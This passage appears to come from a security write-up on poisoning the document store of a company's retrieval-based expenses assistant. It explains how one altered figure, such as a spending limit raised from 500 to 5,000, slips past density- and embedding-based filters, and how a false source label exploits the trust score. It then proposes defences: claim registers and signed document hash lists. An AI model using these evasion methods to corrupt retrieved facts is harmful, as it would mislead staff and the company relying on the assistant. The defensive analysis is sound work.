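When one chunk states the limit, $a-b$ is 1 and a single edit is enough. FilterRAG cannot detect the edit. Changing 500 to 5,000 leaves the number of words the same, and the small model's answer now matches the new figure. Because the density does not change, any threshold that removes the false chunk would also have removed the true one.

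Such an edit barely changes a document's embedding either. Mohanty and colleagues describe RAGShield, a system for catching insiders who alter a number in a genuine document, for instance by raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The embeddings before and after the edit had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

An intruder who can edit the source records can exploit the strongest signal in the trust formula. A text from an approved source scores 0.45 for its source alone, which is above the 0.35 it needs to be kept. Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the defence will never drop a correctly labelled genuine text, but it also protects a false text that an intruder has labelled with the finance department's name. In their tests, the poisoned texts carried the label "POISONED", and they concede that this assumed away much of the problem.

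RAGShield checks a document's claims instead of judging its text. It extracts the figures from each document and compares them with a register drawn from several sources and with a calendar of when each figure may legitimately change. For the expenses assistant, the finance department could keep a register of its approval limits outside the chatbot's database. A program would then flag any chunk that gives a different limit for the same group of staff, whoever appears to have written it and however natural it sounds.

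Checking the claims in stored chunks cannot detect a deleted chunk, so the operator also needs a signed list of every approved document and its hash, stored where the intruder cannot write. Comparing the database with this list reveals both missing and altered documents. Signing each chunk separately would not reveal a deletion, because the signatures on the remaining chunks stay valid. Keeping the list up to date for 20,000 chunks would be tedious, but the company could start with the few documents that set limits on spending.
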